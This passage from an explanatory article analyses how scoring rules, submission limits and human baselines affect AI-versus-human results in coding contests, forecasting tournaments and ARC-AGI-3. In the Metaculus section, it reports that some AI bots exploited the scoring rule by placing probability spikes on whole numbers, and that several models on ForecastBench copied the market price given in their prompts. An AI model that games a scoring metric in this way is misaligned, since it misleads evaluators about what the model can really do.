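The reversal disappeared with OpenAI's next model, o3. When OpenAI ran it on the 2024 problems after the contest, it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, above the gold line. A higher cap could only have raised that score. OpenAI also used a much simpler selection method. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing. o3 often tested its own work by writing a slow but obviously correct program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one, so some of the selection now happened inside the model.

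OpenAI entered the online track of the 2025 IOI under the usual limit on submissions, using a group of general-purpose models and another model to choose among their programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reported that the system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

Samadi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA showed how much of such a result can come from selection. They had gpt-oss-120b, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download), write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 problems. Submitting 50 per problem at random scored 300 points, and submitting those with the longest written reasoning scored 277. Grouping the programs by behaviour and having the model judge pairs of them in a tournament scored 446.75, just above the gold-medal cutoff of 438.3. Critics objected to this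 kind of best-of-many selection at the mathematical olympiad, but here an official limit on submissions applies to everyone.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, also from NVIDIA, made more use of the verdicts in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). In each of five rounds, their system writes up to 200 programs for a problem, submits ten that behave differently from one another, and gives the resulting subtask scores to the model before the next round. On the 2025 problems, their larger model averaged 344 points after one round and 502 after all five. It reached the gold threshold after 30 submissions per problem, and a smaller model reached it after 40. With a cap of 20, neither would have reached gold, although a team that knew about the cap would probably have planned its rounds differently.

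In August 2026 Ficek and colleagues ran an improved version of their system during the IOI itself, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of nearly 400 students, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues believe this is the first time an AI system has outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. After the contest they also ran their standard version five times. It averaged 522, but its lowest score was 495, slightly below Xu's. Even that score was well above the gold-medal cutoff of 361, and so above the typical contestant's.

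### The 2025 collegiate finals

At the ICPC finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while no human team solved more than 11. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said that the system's first answer was correct on 11 of the problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The eight rejected submissions add 160 minutes to its time, but time only separates teams that solved the same number of problems, so the system would have finished first whatever its total time.

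Google's system solved ten problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, which Lin and Cheng (2025) say would have placed it second, in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. The University of Tokyo also solved ten, in 1,116 minutes. Google started ten minutes after the students, but adding ten minutes to each of its problems raises its total only to 777. Each rejected try on a solved problem adds 20 minutes, so Google would have needed 22 more of them, counting from 677 minutes, to lose second place to Tokyo.

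The ICPC's final scoreboard (2025) lists every team's attempts on each problem, so anyone can rescore the contest. The table gives OpenAI's result and those of the top five human teams.

| Contestant | Solved | Solved on first try | Rejected tries on solved problems | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 11 | 8 | 160 |
| St Petersburg State University | 11 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
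| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 3 | 7 | 140 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| Peking University | 9 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

If only first tries counted, OpenAI would still win, by 11 problems to Tokyo's nine, but the ranking of human teams would change a great deal. St Petersburg would fall from first place to behind more than twenty other teams. Removing the official 20-minute penalty for each rejected try would change the ranking far less. A few neighbouring teams would swap places, but every medal would go to the team that actually won it.

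A much harsher penalty could put a human team ahead. Suppose each rejected try took away a fraction *k* of a solved problem. OpenAI would score 12 − 8*k* and Tokyo 10 − *k*, so Tokyo would win if *k* were more than 2/7, or about 0.29. But all eight of OpenAI's rejected tries came on one problem, and a system that knew the rule could have given up on that problem after the first rejection. It would then have scored 11 − *k*, one point ahead of Tokyo at every value of *k*. As with the quiz answers, applying a new penalty to old tries exaggerates the penalty's effect.

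Google's rank depends more on the scoring rule. Its system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and ten within three hours. At the three-hour mark, Tsinghua led the human teams with nine and St Petersburg had eight, so Google would have beaten every university if the contest had stopped then. By the end, St Petersburg had solved 11 to Google's ten. The teams would have ordered their work differently in a shorter contest, so this reversal is only approximate, but it is consistent with the chess results, where less time favoured the machine.

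OpenAI's lead also holds against a pooled human baseline. The 139 teams together solved every problem except C, so counting every problem that at least one team solved gives humans a score of 11. Google's system solved C within half an hour.

Because entries are ranked first by problems solved, a system can win a medal even after a very large number of tries. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports ten solved problems from the same finals and claims fourth place, with eight of the ten needing no more than 100 submissions. Only three human teams solved ten or more, so any entry that solves ten finishes fourth at worst, however many tries it used. A problem solved on the hundredth try would add 1,980 penalty minutes, more than the champions' time for the whole contest.

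Ficek and colleagues set the gold threshold at nine solved problems because the fourth-placed team solved nine. The next thirteen teams also solved nine, and time alone separated fourth place from seventeenth. A machine that solved nine could therefore have placed anywhere from fourth to eighteenth, depending on its speed and its rejected attempts.

The ICPC scheduled its next finals for 15–20 November 2026 in Dubai. No AI results from them seem to have appeared by early December.

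### The same programs under both rules

Olympiads and collegiate contests use different problems, so comparing results across them does not isolate the effect of partial credit. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison. It contains 403 problems from 72 contests at 14 informatics olympiads held between 2023 and 2025, along with the official tests, the points for each subtask and the human results. A model's *human percentile* is the share of human contestants it beats on total subtask points, averaged across contests.

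They also reported the share of problems each model solved completely, which is closer to the ICPC's rule.

| Model | Problems fully solved | Share of all points | Contests with a gold-medal score | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 81.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 60.1% | 62.8% | 50.0% | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5% | 51.3% | 31.9% | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, standard effort | 47.8% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 59.9 |

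The standard version of gpt-oss-120b beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on the number of full solutions but trails it on subtask points. Gemini's lead grows to 12 points when measured by human percentile. A model's percentile depends on how the human scores are distributed, since a few extra points can move it past many contestants where scores are close together.

The average also doesn't show how much a model's results vary between contests. GPT-5 won gold in half of the contests, which required beating about 90% of the contestants. If it beat an average of 95% in those, it must have beaten only about 69% in the others to average 81.8% overall. Zou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, which is now several generations old, fell short of top contestants, who usually place above the 90th percentile. That is true of its average over all the contests, but not of any of the 36 in which it won gold.

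The number of tries also affects these figures. Zou and colleagues had each model write eight programs per problem and kept the one with the highest score. The percentiles would probably be lower with one try and higher with the 50 that the IOI allows, so they do not show how a model would have placed under contest rules.

### AtCoder in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 heuristic finals, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, beat 11 other people and a model from OpenAI, finishing about 9.5% ahead of the model, which came second. That percentage is a poor measure of the difference in skill, because the scale is particular to the problem, and adding the same number to every score would shrink the percentage without changing the order. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the model led for most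 of the ten hours, so a shorter final might well have had a different winner.

That December, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a shorter event, a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest with 804 human participants. Yoichi Iwata, who runs these contests for AtCoder, said the agent had tended to do best in short ones. Under a scoring rule that covers all its contests, the agent looked much less impressive, with a rating equivalent to 66th place among active users.

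OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, and the contest lasted two days. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. Like time handicaps between chess engines, his estimate expresses the lead as extra time, which is easier to interpret than a percentage.

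In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The 12 finalists together solved only problems A, B and D, so no weighting of the five problems could put a person ahead. Ending the contest after two hours would not have changed the winner either, because the system had by then solved three problems and no person had solved more than one.

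Counting only first submissions is the one change to how attempts are counted that might reverse the result. The system failed several times on D and E before solving them, so it would keep A, B and C at most. A person who solved A, B and D on the first try would then also have three problems, and the winner would depend on how many points C and D were worth. This rule is harsh for problems this hard, and a system competing under it would have tested its programs for longer before submitting. In the heuristic division, only a different problem or more time for the human contestants seems likely to change the winner.

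### Equal limits, unequal resources

A rule that penalised the use of computing might still favour the human contestants, but nobody can apply one to OpenAI's results without knowing how much computing its systems used. Borys Minaiev, who works on those systems, described the 2026 AtCoder entry as a model with a small harness to scale up computing during the contest. He said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and had no internet access. Samadi and colleagues complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the computing budget nor the method behind its 2025 IOI result.

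Other teams have published more about the resources they used. Sakana AI's agent made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google in four hours, for about $1,300 in total. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at the 2026 IOI, or at most 7,600 chip-hours over the two sessions. Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a comparison under equal limits on time and submissions, not with equal resources.

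Contest organisers can check the submitted programs but usually not the system that wrote them. At the 2025 ICPC finals, an official judge graded OpenAI's submissions alongside the students', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC confirmed Google's solutions but did not validate its system, processes or model.

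Limits on submissions also count only the programs sent to the judge. OpenAI's system could run its programs in a sandbox, and Google's used several agents that proposed solutions, tested them and improved on one another's work. People can test before submitting too, but three students with one computer can test only one program at a time. At the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA's system wrote up to 1,800 programs for each problem and chose 50 of them.

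NVIDIA's full-precision model scored 59.4% on the 2025 IOI problems with a single program per problem. A compressed version scored 52.8% but ran 3.7 times as fast, and the researchers entered it in the live contest because having more candidate programs helped more than having better ones. If the IOI had allowed only one submission per problem, the slower model might have been the better choice.

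## Forecasting tournaments: AI against superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, contestants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them afterwards. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong, so the organisers need a rule that turns each probability and outcome into points. Two long-running projects, ForecastBench and the contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, compare AI systems with some of the best human forecasters. The humans led both in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 both were close to a tie.

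### Brier scores and log scores

The *Brier score*, which the quiz bowl study also used, averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The *log score* is the average natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecaster and negative for everyone else. A forecast of 80% earns a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of −0.22 if the event happens, and 0.64 and −1.61 if it doesn't.

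Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the first is smallest when *f* = *p*. The expected log score is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope, *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), is positive when *f* is below *p* and negative when *f* is above *p*, so the score peaks at *f* = *p*.

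Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of the distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, the expected distance is *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *f* rises when *p* is above one half. Someone who believes 70% should therefore report 100%. The calibration score in the quiz bowl study had the same flaw.

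Two proper scoring rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose nine out of ten forecast events happen. A person gives each event an 80% chance, and a machine gives each one 99%. The table adds two more forecasters for comparison.

| Forecast for every event | Brier score (lower is better) | Mean log score (higher is better) | Mean distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the person) | 0.100 | −0.362 | 0.260 |
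| 99% (the machine) | 0.098 | −0.470 | 0.108 |
| 90% | 0.090 | −0.325 | 0.180 |
| 100% | 0.100 | minus infinity | 0.100 |

The machine has the better Brier score, but the person has the better log score. Nearly all of the machine's penalty comes from the one event that didn't happen. For that event, the machine's Brier penalty is 0.98 and the person's is 0.64, while their log penalties are 4.6 and 1.6. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit. The machine would have won under both rules if fewer than about 6.6% of the events had failed to happen, and the person would have won under both if more than about 10.5% had.

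This is a ranking reversal in the strict sense, and a cleaner one than in the exams and coding contests, because both rules are proper. Under either, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, though someone who cares only about finishing first has a reason to gamble. The choice between the rules depends on how bad a confident mistake is. The log score is more useful to someone who would stake everything on a 99% forecast.

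The mean distance puts the 100% forecaster first and the 90% forecaster, whose probabilities matched the actual frequency, third.

### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Every two weeks it has a set of 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and Wikipedia. One example is whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and include whether a human will step on Mars by 2030.

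The human baseline is a group of *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered one set of questions on a single day in July 2024, and the group is scored on its median forecast for each question.

AI systems have since answered different questions, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 on Metaculus questions from 2024. That is better than the 0.149 that earlier researchers reported for a human crowd on one set of questions, but worse than the 0.121 that others reported on another set. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because one set may have been easier. On the questions that Metaculus's paid forecasters also answered, o3 did much worse than they did.

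ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who matches the market's score gets zero. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is from the questions that forecasters have in common. The benchmark then adds a constant so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

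Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, admit a weakness in this method. GPT-4.5, the leading model at the time, had not answered any of the superforecasters' questions, so they could compare the two only through other models that had questions in common with each.

The overall score gives market questions and dataset questions equal weight. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question in their overall score. A few surprising events could move that score noticeably.

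In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as proper, but corrected this after readers objected. For a single question, the index is 1 minus the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. This distortion is already small over ten questions. ForecastBench averages each forecaster's Brier scores over hundreds of questions before converting, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. If it converted each question's score before averaging, the ranking would match the last column of the table above.

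Switching from the Brier score to the new Brier Index moved ForecastBench's predicted date for AI to catch up with superforecasters from March to May 2027, although the data were the same. The date changed because ForecastBench made each prediction by drawing a straight line through past results, and the index is not a linear function of the score.

### From October 2025 to July 2026

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Relative to that baseline, the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. AI was already better than the typical person. The public's median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues projected that the best models would match the superforecasters in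 November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

| Date | Questions | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | all (Brier) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | all (Brier) | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| March 2026 | all (Brier Index) | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| April 2026 | market only (Brier Index) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | market only (Brier Index) | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores from the published data in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and traced the fall to the constant that ForecastBench adds back. This constant rises when the pool of questions gets harder, and it had risen by 37%. Relative to the market, the superforecasters' score was the same on both dates. Anyone who compared their April score of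 80.3 with the AI score of 76.6 from August would wrongly conclude that people still had a comfortable lead.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For each system, it calculated a one-sided *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The *p*-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

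A high *p*-value means that the data cannot separate two forecasters, which happens easily when there are few questions. It does not show that they are equal. The Cassi result is a tie as far as anyone can tell, while a *p*-value of 0.14 is still weak evidence that the superforecasters were ahead. The institute wrote that the ranges of uncertainty overlapped substantially, that the results fitted parity better than outperformance, and that they could shift as more questions resolved. It also warned that extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

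### Which questions, and which leaderboard

AI systems caught up with superforecasters at different times on different types of question. In October 2025, superforecasters led on both dataset and market questions. According to the institute, AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026, and Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions that summer. The institute considers the second result more significant because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before.

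The institute first ranks a new system on its *preliminary* leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and needs about ten days of results. After 50 days the system moves to the *tournament* leaderboard, which includes market questions and produces the overall score.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.) By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. The superforecasters were first overall on the tournament board throughout this period, and their lead was widest on market questions. A journalist could have accurately cited one board to report that AI had overtaken superforecasters and the other, in the same week, to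 report that it had not. In July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and it would take weeks to learn how many would stay there.

ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries by August 2026, which creates another problem, because the luckiest of many similar systems will look better than it is. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that, with enough evaluations, a system would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

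### One system against a crowd

A reader who commented on *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought the comparison unfair to the machines, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The size of this effect can be worked out for averages. When several people forecast the same question,

average of their Brier scores = Brier score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts.

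Suppose two people forecast 60% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625. Pooling therefore improves the score by 0.0225, which is the variance of the two forecasts, and the gain would be the same if the event had not happened. Forecasts 15 points either side of their average are common on uncertain questions, and the gain from pooling them is slightly larger than the gap of 0.020 between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5.

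The identity holds exactly only for the average. ForecastBench uses the median, which usually behaves similarly, so GPT-4.5 may have been about as good as a typical individual superforecaster even though it lost to the group. The comparison has since become more even, because Cassi's system combines several models' forecasts before another model produces the final one.

Good Judgment objects that the same baseline is too weak. It says the benchmark averaged about eight superforecasters per question, while Good Judgment uses at least 16 even for a basic job. They worked under severe time pressure and not in teams, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. Both objections can be right, since the baseline is stronger than one good forecaster and probably weaker than a well-run team. The July result supports the claim that AI has matched a small, hurried crowd, but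 it is little evidence of how AI compares with the best forecasts many people can make together.

### Copying the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench gives tournament systems the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point on the rest. This was enough to rank it first among the AI systems on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

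Dominus calculated that in August 2026 a system that always submitted the price in its prompt would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. The benchmark's own simple models averaged about 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%. With the price they averaged 68.1, which is still lower than the score for copying it.

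A stricter test compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompt. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many entries. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close, beating the market's Brier score by an average of 0.0173 and 0.0220 respectively. Each result would be significant without the correction. Dominus argues that it's fair to leave the correction out for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

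The superforecasters could also see the market price, and their written reasons refer to it, including one that agreed with a market at 36%. A fair comparison therefore measures how much each side improves on the price. By that measure, Cassi's system and the superforecasters are about level, while most other systems add nothing or make the forecast worse.

Similarity to the market doesn't prove that a system copies it, since two good forecasters will often agree, as Dominus points out. Copying doesn't matter to someone who only wants an accurate probability, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs a forecast on a question that no market covers, because most of these scores are weak evidence of how the system would do there.

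### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the July announcement, mainly objected to the frozen human baseline. AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts come from one engagement in 2024, with hardly any discussion or updating. The sources of the dataset questions have also been public since then, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters could not. The company also doubted that market questions test judgment as well as the institute claims, noting that some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions.

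Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut. One correct forecast of 100% is poor evidence of judgment under either the Brier score or the log score. The superforecasters' Brier score was less than 0.01 better than that of a market at 92%, and their log score would have included an infinite penalty if the Fed had held rates.

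Superforecasters may well be able to beat markets more generally. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, with Alaska, then undecided, counted as a Democratic win. About three quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the Democratic candidates a better chance than the market did and all three won. Results in one election tend to move together, so these three races are closer to one successful forecast than to three separate ones.

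The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with a range of values. No results seem to have appeared by early December. New forecasts would remove most of the extrapolation, at least for a while. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 design would only delay the same problem. It wants an open contest in which people can work together and update their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers choose.

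### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having humans and AIs answer the same questions at about the same time. It pays professional forecasters (*Pros*), chosen for their record on the site, to compete against *bots*, which are AI systems built mostly by outside developers.

The head-to-head score is a log score. On each question it takes the probability that each team gave to what happened, and computes

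100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

A score of zero means the bots and the Pros tied, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave 75%, the score is −22. The score needs no adjustment for difficulty because both teams forecast the same question. For questions with numerical answers, each team spreads probability over a range, and the score compares how much each put near the true value.

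| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The last column converts the scores back from logarithms. The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither of the last two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer score on 1 December, with a two-sided *p*-value of 0.935. If the summer contest had roughly 100 shared questions, as the spring one did, the Pros' total lead was about 26 points. They would gain 25 points over the bots from a single question if they said 90%, the bots said 70%, and the event happened.

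In spring, the 95% range for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest true lead. The change from mid-2025 is much too large to be noise. Metaculus titled its spring report, also by Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

How Metaculus forms the teams matters more than the remaining gap between bots and Pros. It ranks the bots on questions that the Pros do not answer, selects the top ten, and uses the median of their forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It also uses the median for the ten Pros. In summer, a team of all 274 bots would have scored −12.08, close to the result from two years earlier, when the models were far weaker. The claim that bots are level with the Pros therefore applies to the ten selected bots, not to bots in general.

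The Pros do better against the bots when forecasters are ranked individually than when they are pooled into teams. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Since the teams were nearly tied, pooling must have helped the bots more than the Pros, probably in part because the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already included some of the group's knowledge. The individual ranking therefore somewhat overstates the Pros' individual skill. Timing helped the bots a little, because they forecast in the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three-day window and could use newer information.

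Some bots also exploited the score itself. Metaculus sometimes set up questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, as if any decimal were possible. Bots could put all their probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of aircraft. This was impractical for people, who had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus rescored such questions as lists of separate outcomes when it noticed them. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range. This spares bots the enormous penalties a log score would give their worst answers, though people cannot enter such forecasts either.

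Ranking the bots by average score instead of total score also changes their order. Metaculus uses total points, partly so that a bot cannot win by getting lucky on a few questions. One entry from the company Preseen, which answered fewer questions than its rivals, came fifth in spring by total and would have ranked second among the top ten by average.

### Open tournaments

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about 50 questions a season, ranks people and bots as individuals. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called this a statistical dead heat and suggested that bots were probably slightly better in finance and humans slightly better elsewhere. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held first place and five of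 the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

A ranking over 50 questions is noisy. Lu cites an estimate that in a tournament of that length, a clearly noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. Only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten of the interim summer standings. A single tournament win is therefore weak evidence that either humans or bots forecast better, although the steady rise in the number of bots near the top is harder to attribute to luck.

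By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He expected their lead to shrink on other kinds, such as conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and the experts he spoke to thought top superforecasters were still ahead.

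## ARC-AGI-3: scoring puzzle solvers by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions, and players are scored on how few moves they need to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that every leading model scored below 1%. By November a model had scored 100%. The human figure is the share of games people could solve, not a score based on moves, and a typical human tester would probably have scored about 50%.

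Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and must work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, which open one after another. *VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) describes one game in which black pieces move together with their mirror images and the player must cover every yellow target. Its third level adds a mirror line that the player can move. The foundation published 25 of the games, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a prize competition.

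### From moves to a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* starts by scoring each level. It divides the human baseline (the number of moves a person needed) by the number the AI needed and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the AI scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only inputs that affect the game count as moves, so a model can reason for as long as it likes or run its own programs without lowering its score.

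An AI that beats the baseline scores more than 100% on a level, up to 115%. (The formula in the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%.) A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so in a six-level game the last level is worth 29% of the score and the first about 5%. The score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a player who finishes the first four of six levels gets at most 10/21, or 48%. The final score is the average over all the games.

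Squaring can decide which of two players scores higher. Suppose one AI finishes all six levels of every game but always takes twice as many moves as the baseline, while another matches the baseline on the first four levels and never solves the fifth.

| Rule | Six levels, twice the moves | Four levels, baseline moves |
|---|---|---|
| Official rule | 25% | 48% |
| Same rule without squaring | 50% | 48% |
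| Completion only, later levels weigh more | 100% | 48% |
| Completion only, equal weights | 100% | 67% |

The slower AI wins under every rule except the official one. To tie under that rule, it would have to cut its moves to about 1.45 times the baseline.

Because a level can score up to 115%, high scores on some levels can make up for a low score on another. A player who earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game can take 26% more moves than the baseline on the sixth and still score 100% for the game.

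### Whose moves set the baseline

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt and had not seen the game before.

At launch, the baseline on each level was the second-lowest number of moves any tester had needed, and the cap was 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline would become the *upper median*, which is the middle number of moves among people who finished the level or, if the number of finishers is even, the higher of the middle two. With four or five finishers, that is the third-lowest number. ARC Prize had found a level where an early choice, made before the player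 could know better, put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so the old baseline partly measured luck. It also raised the cap to 115%, because under the old cap a tester could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

The foundation put the net effect at about half a percentage point. Neither change can lower a score, because the upper median is never below the second-lowest number of moves. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% in The Decoder's launch report to 0.20% in the April technical paper, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Something besides the rule must have changed, perhaps the settings or the runs. Differences this small between models that solve almost nothing are probably not worth interpreting.

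The median also covers only people who finished the level. Only two of the 12 attempts at the public game sp80 reached the end, so the "median" player on its last level is the slower of those two, and the ten who failed don't affect the baseline. With two or three finishers, the upper median is the second-best player, the same as under the old rule. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three completions, so if the baselines come from these published plays, the April change made no difference on the last and most valuable level of those games.

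### What a typical tester would score

"100% solvable by humans" means that at least two testers completed each game. Of the 342 attempts that the foundation published for the 25 public games, only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten testers finished the easiest game, while two of 14 finished the hardest.

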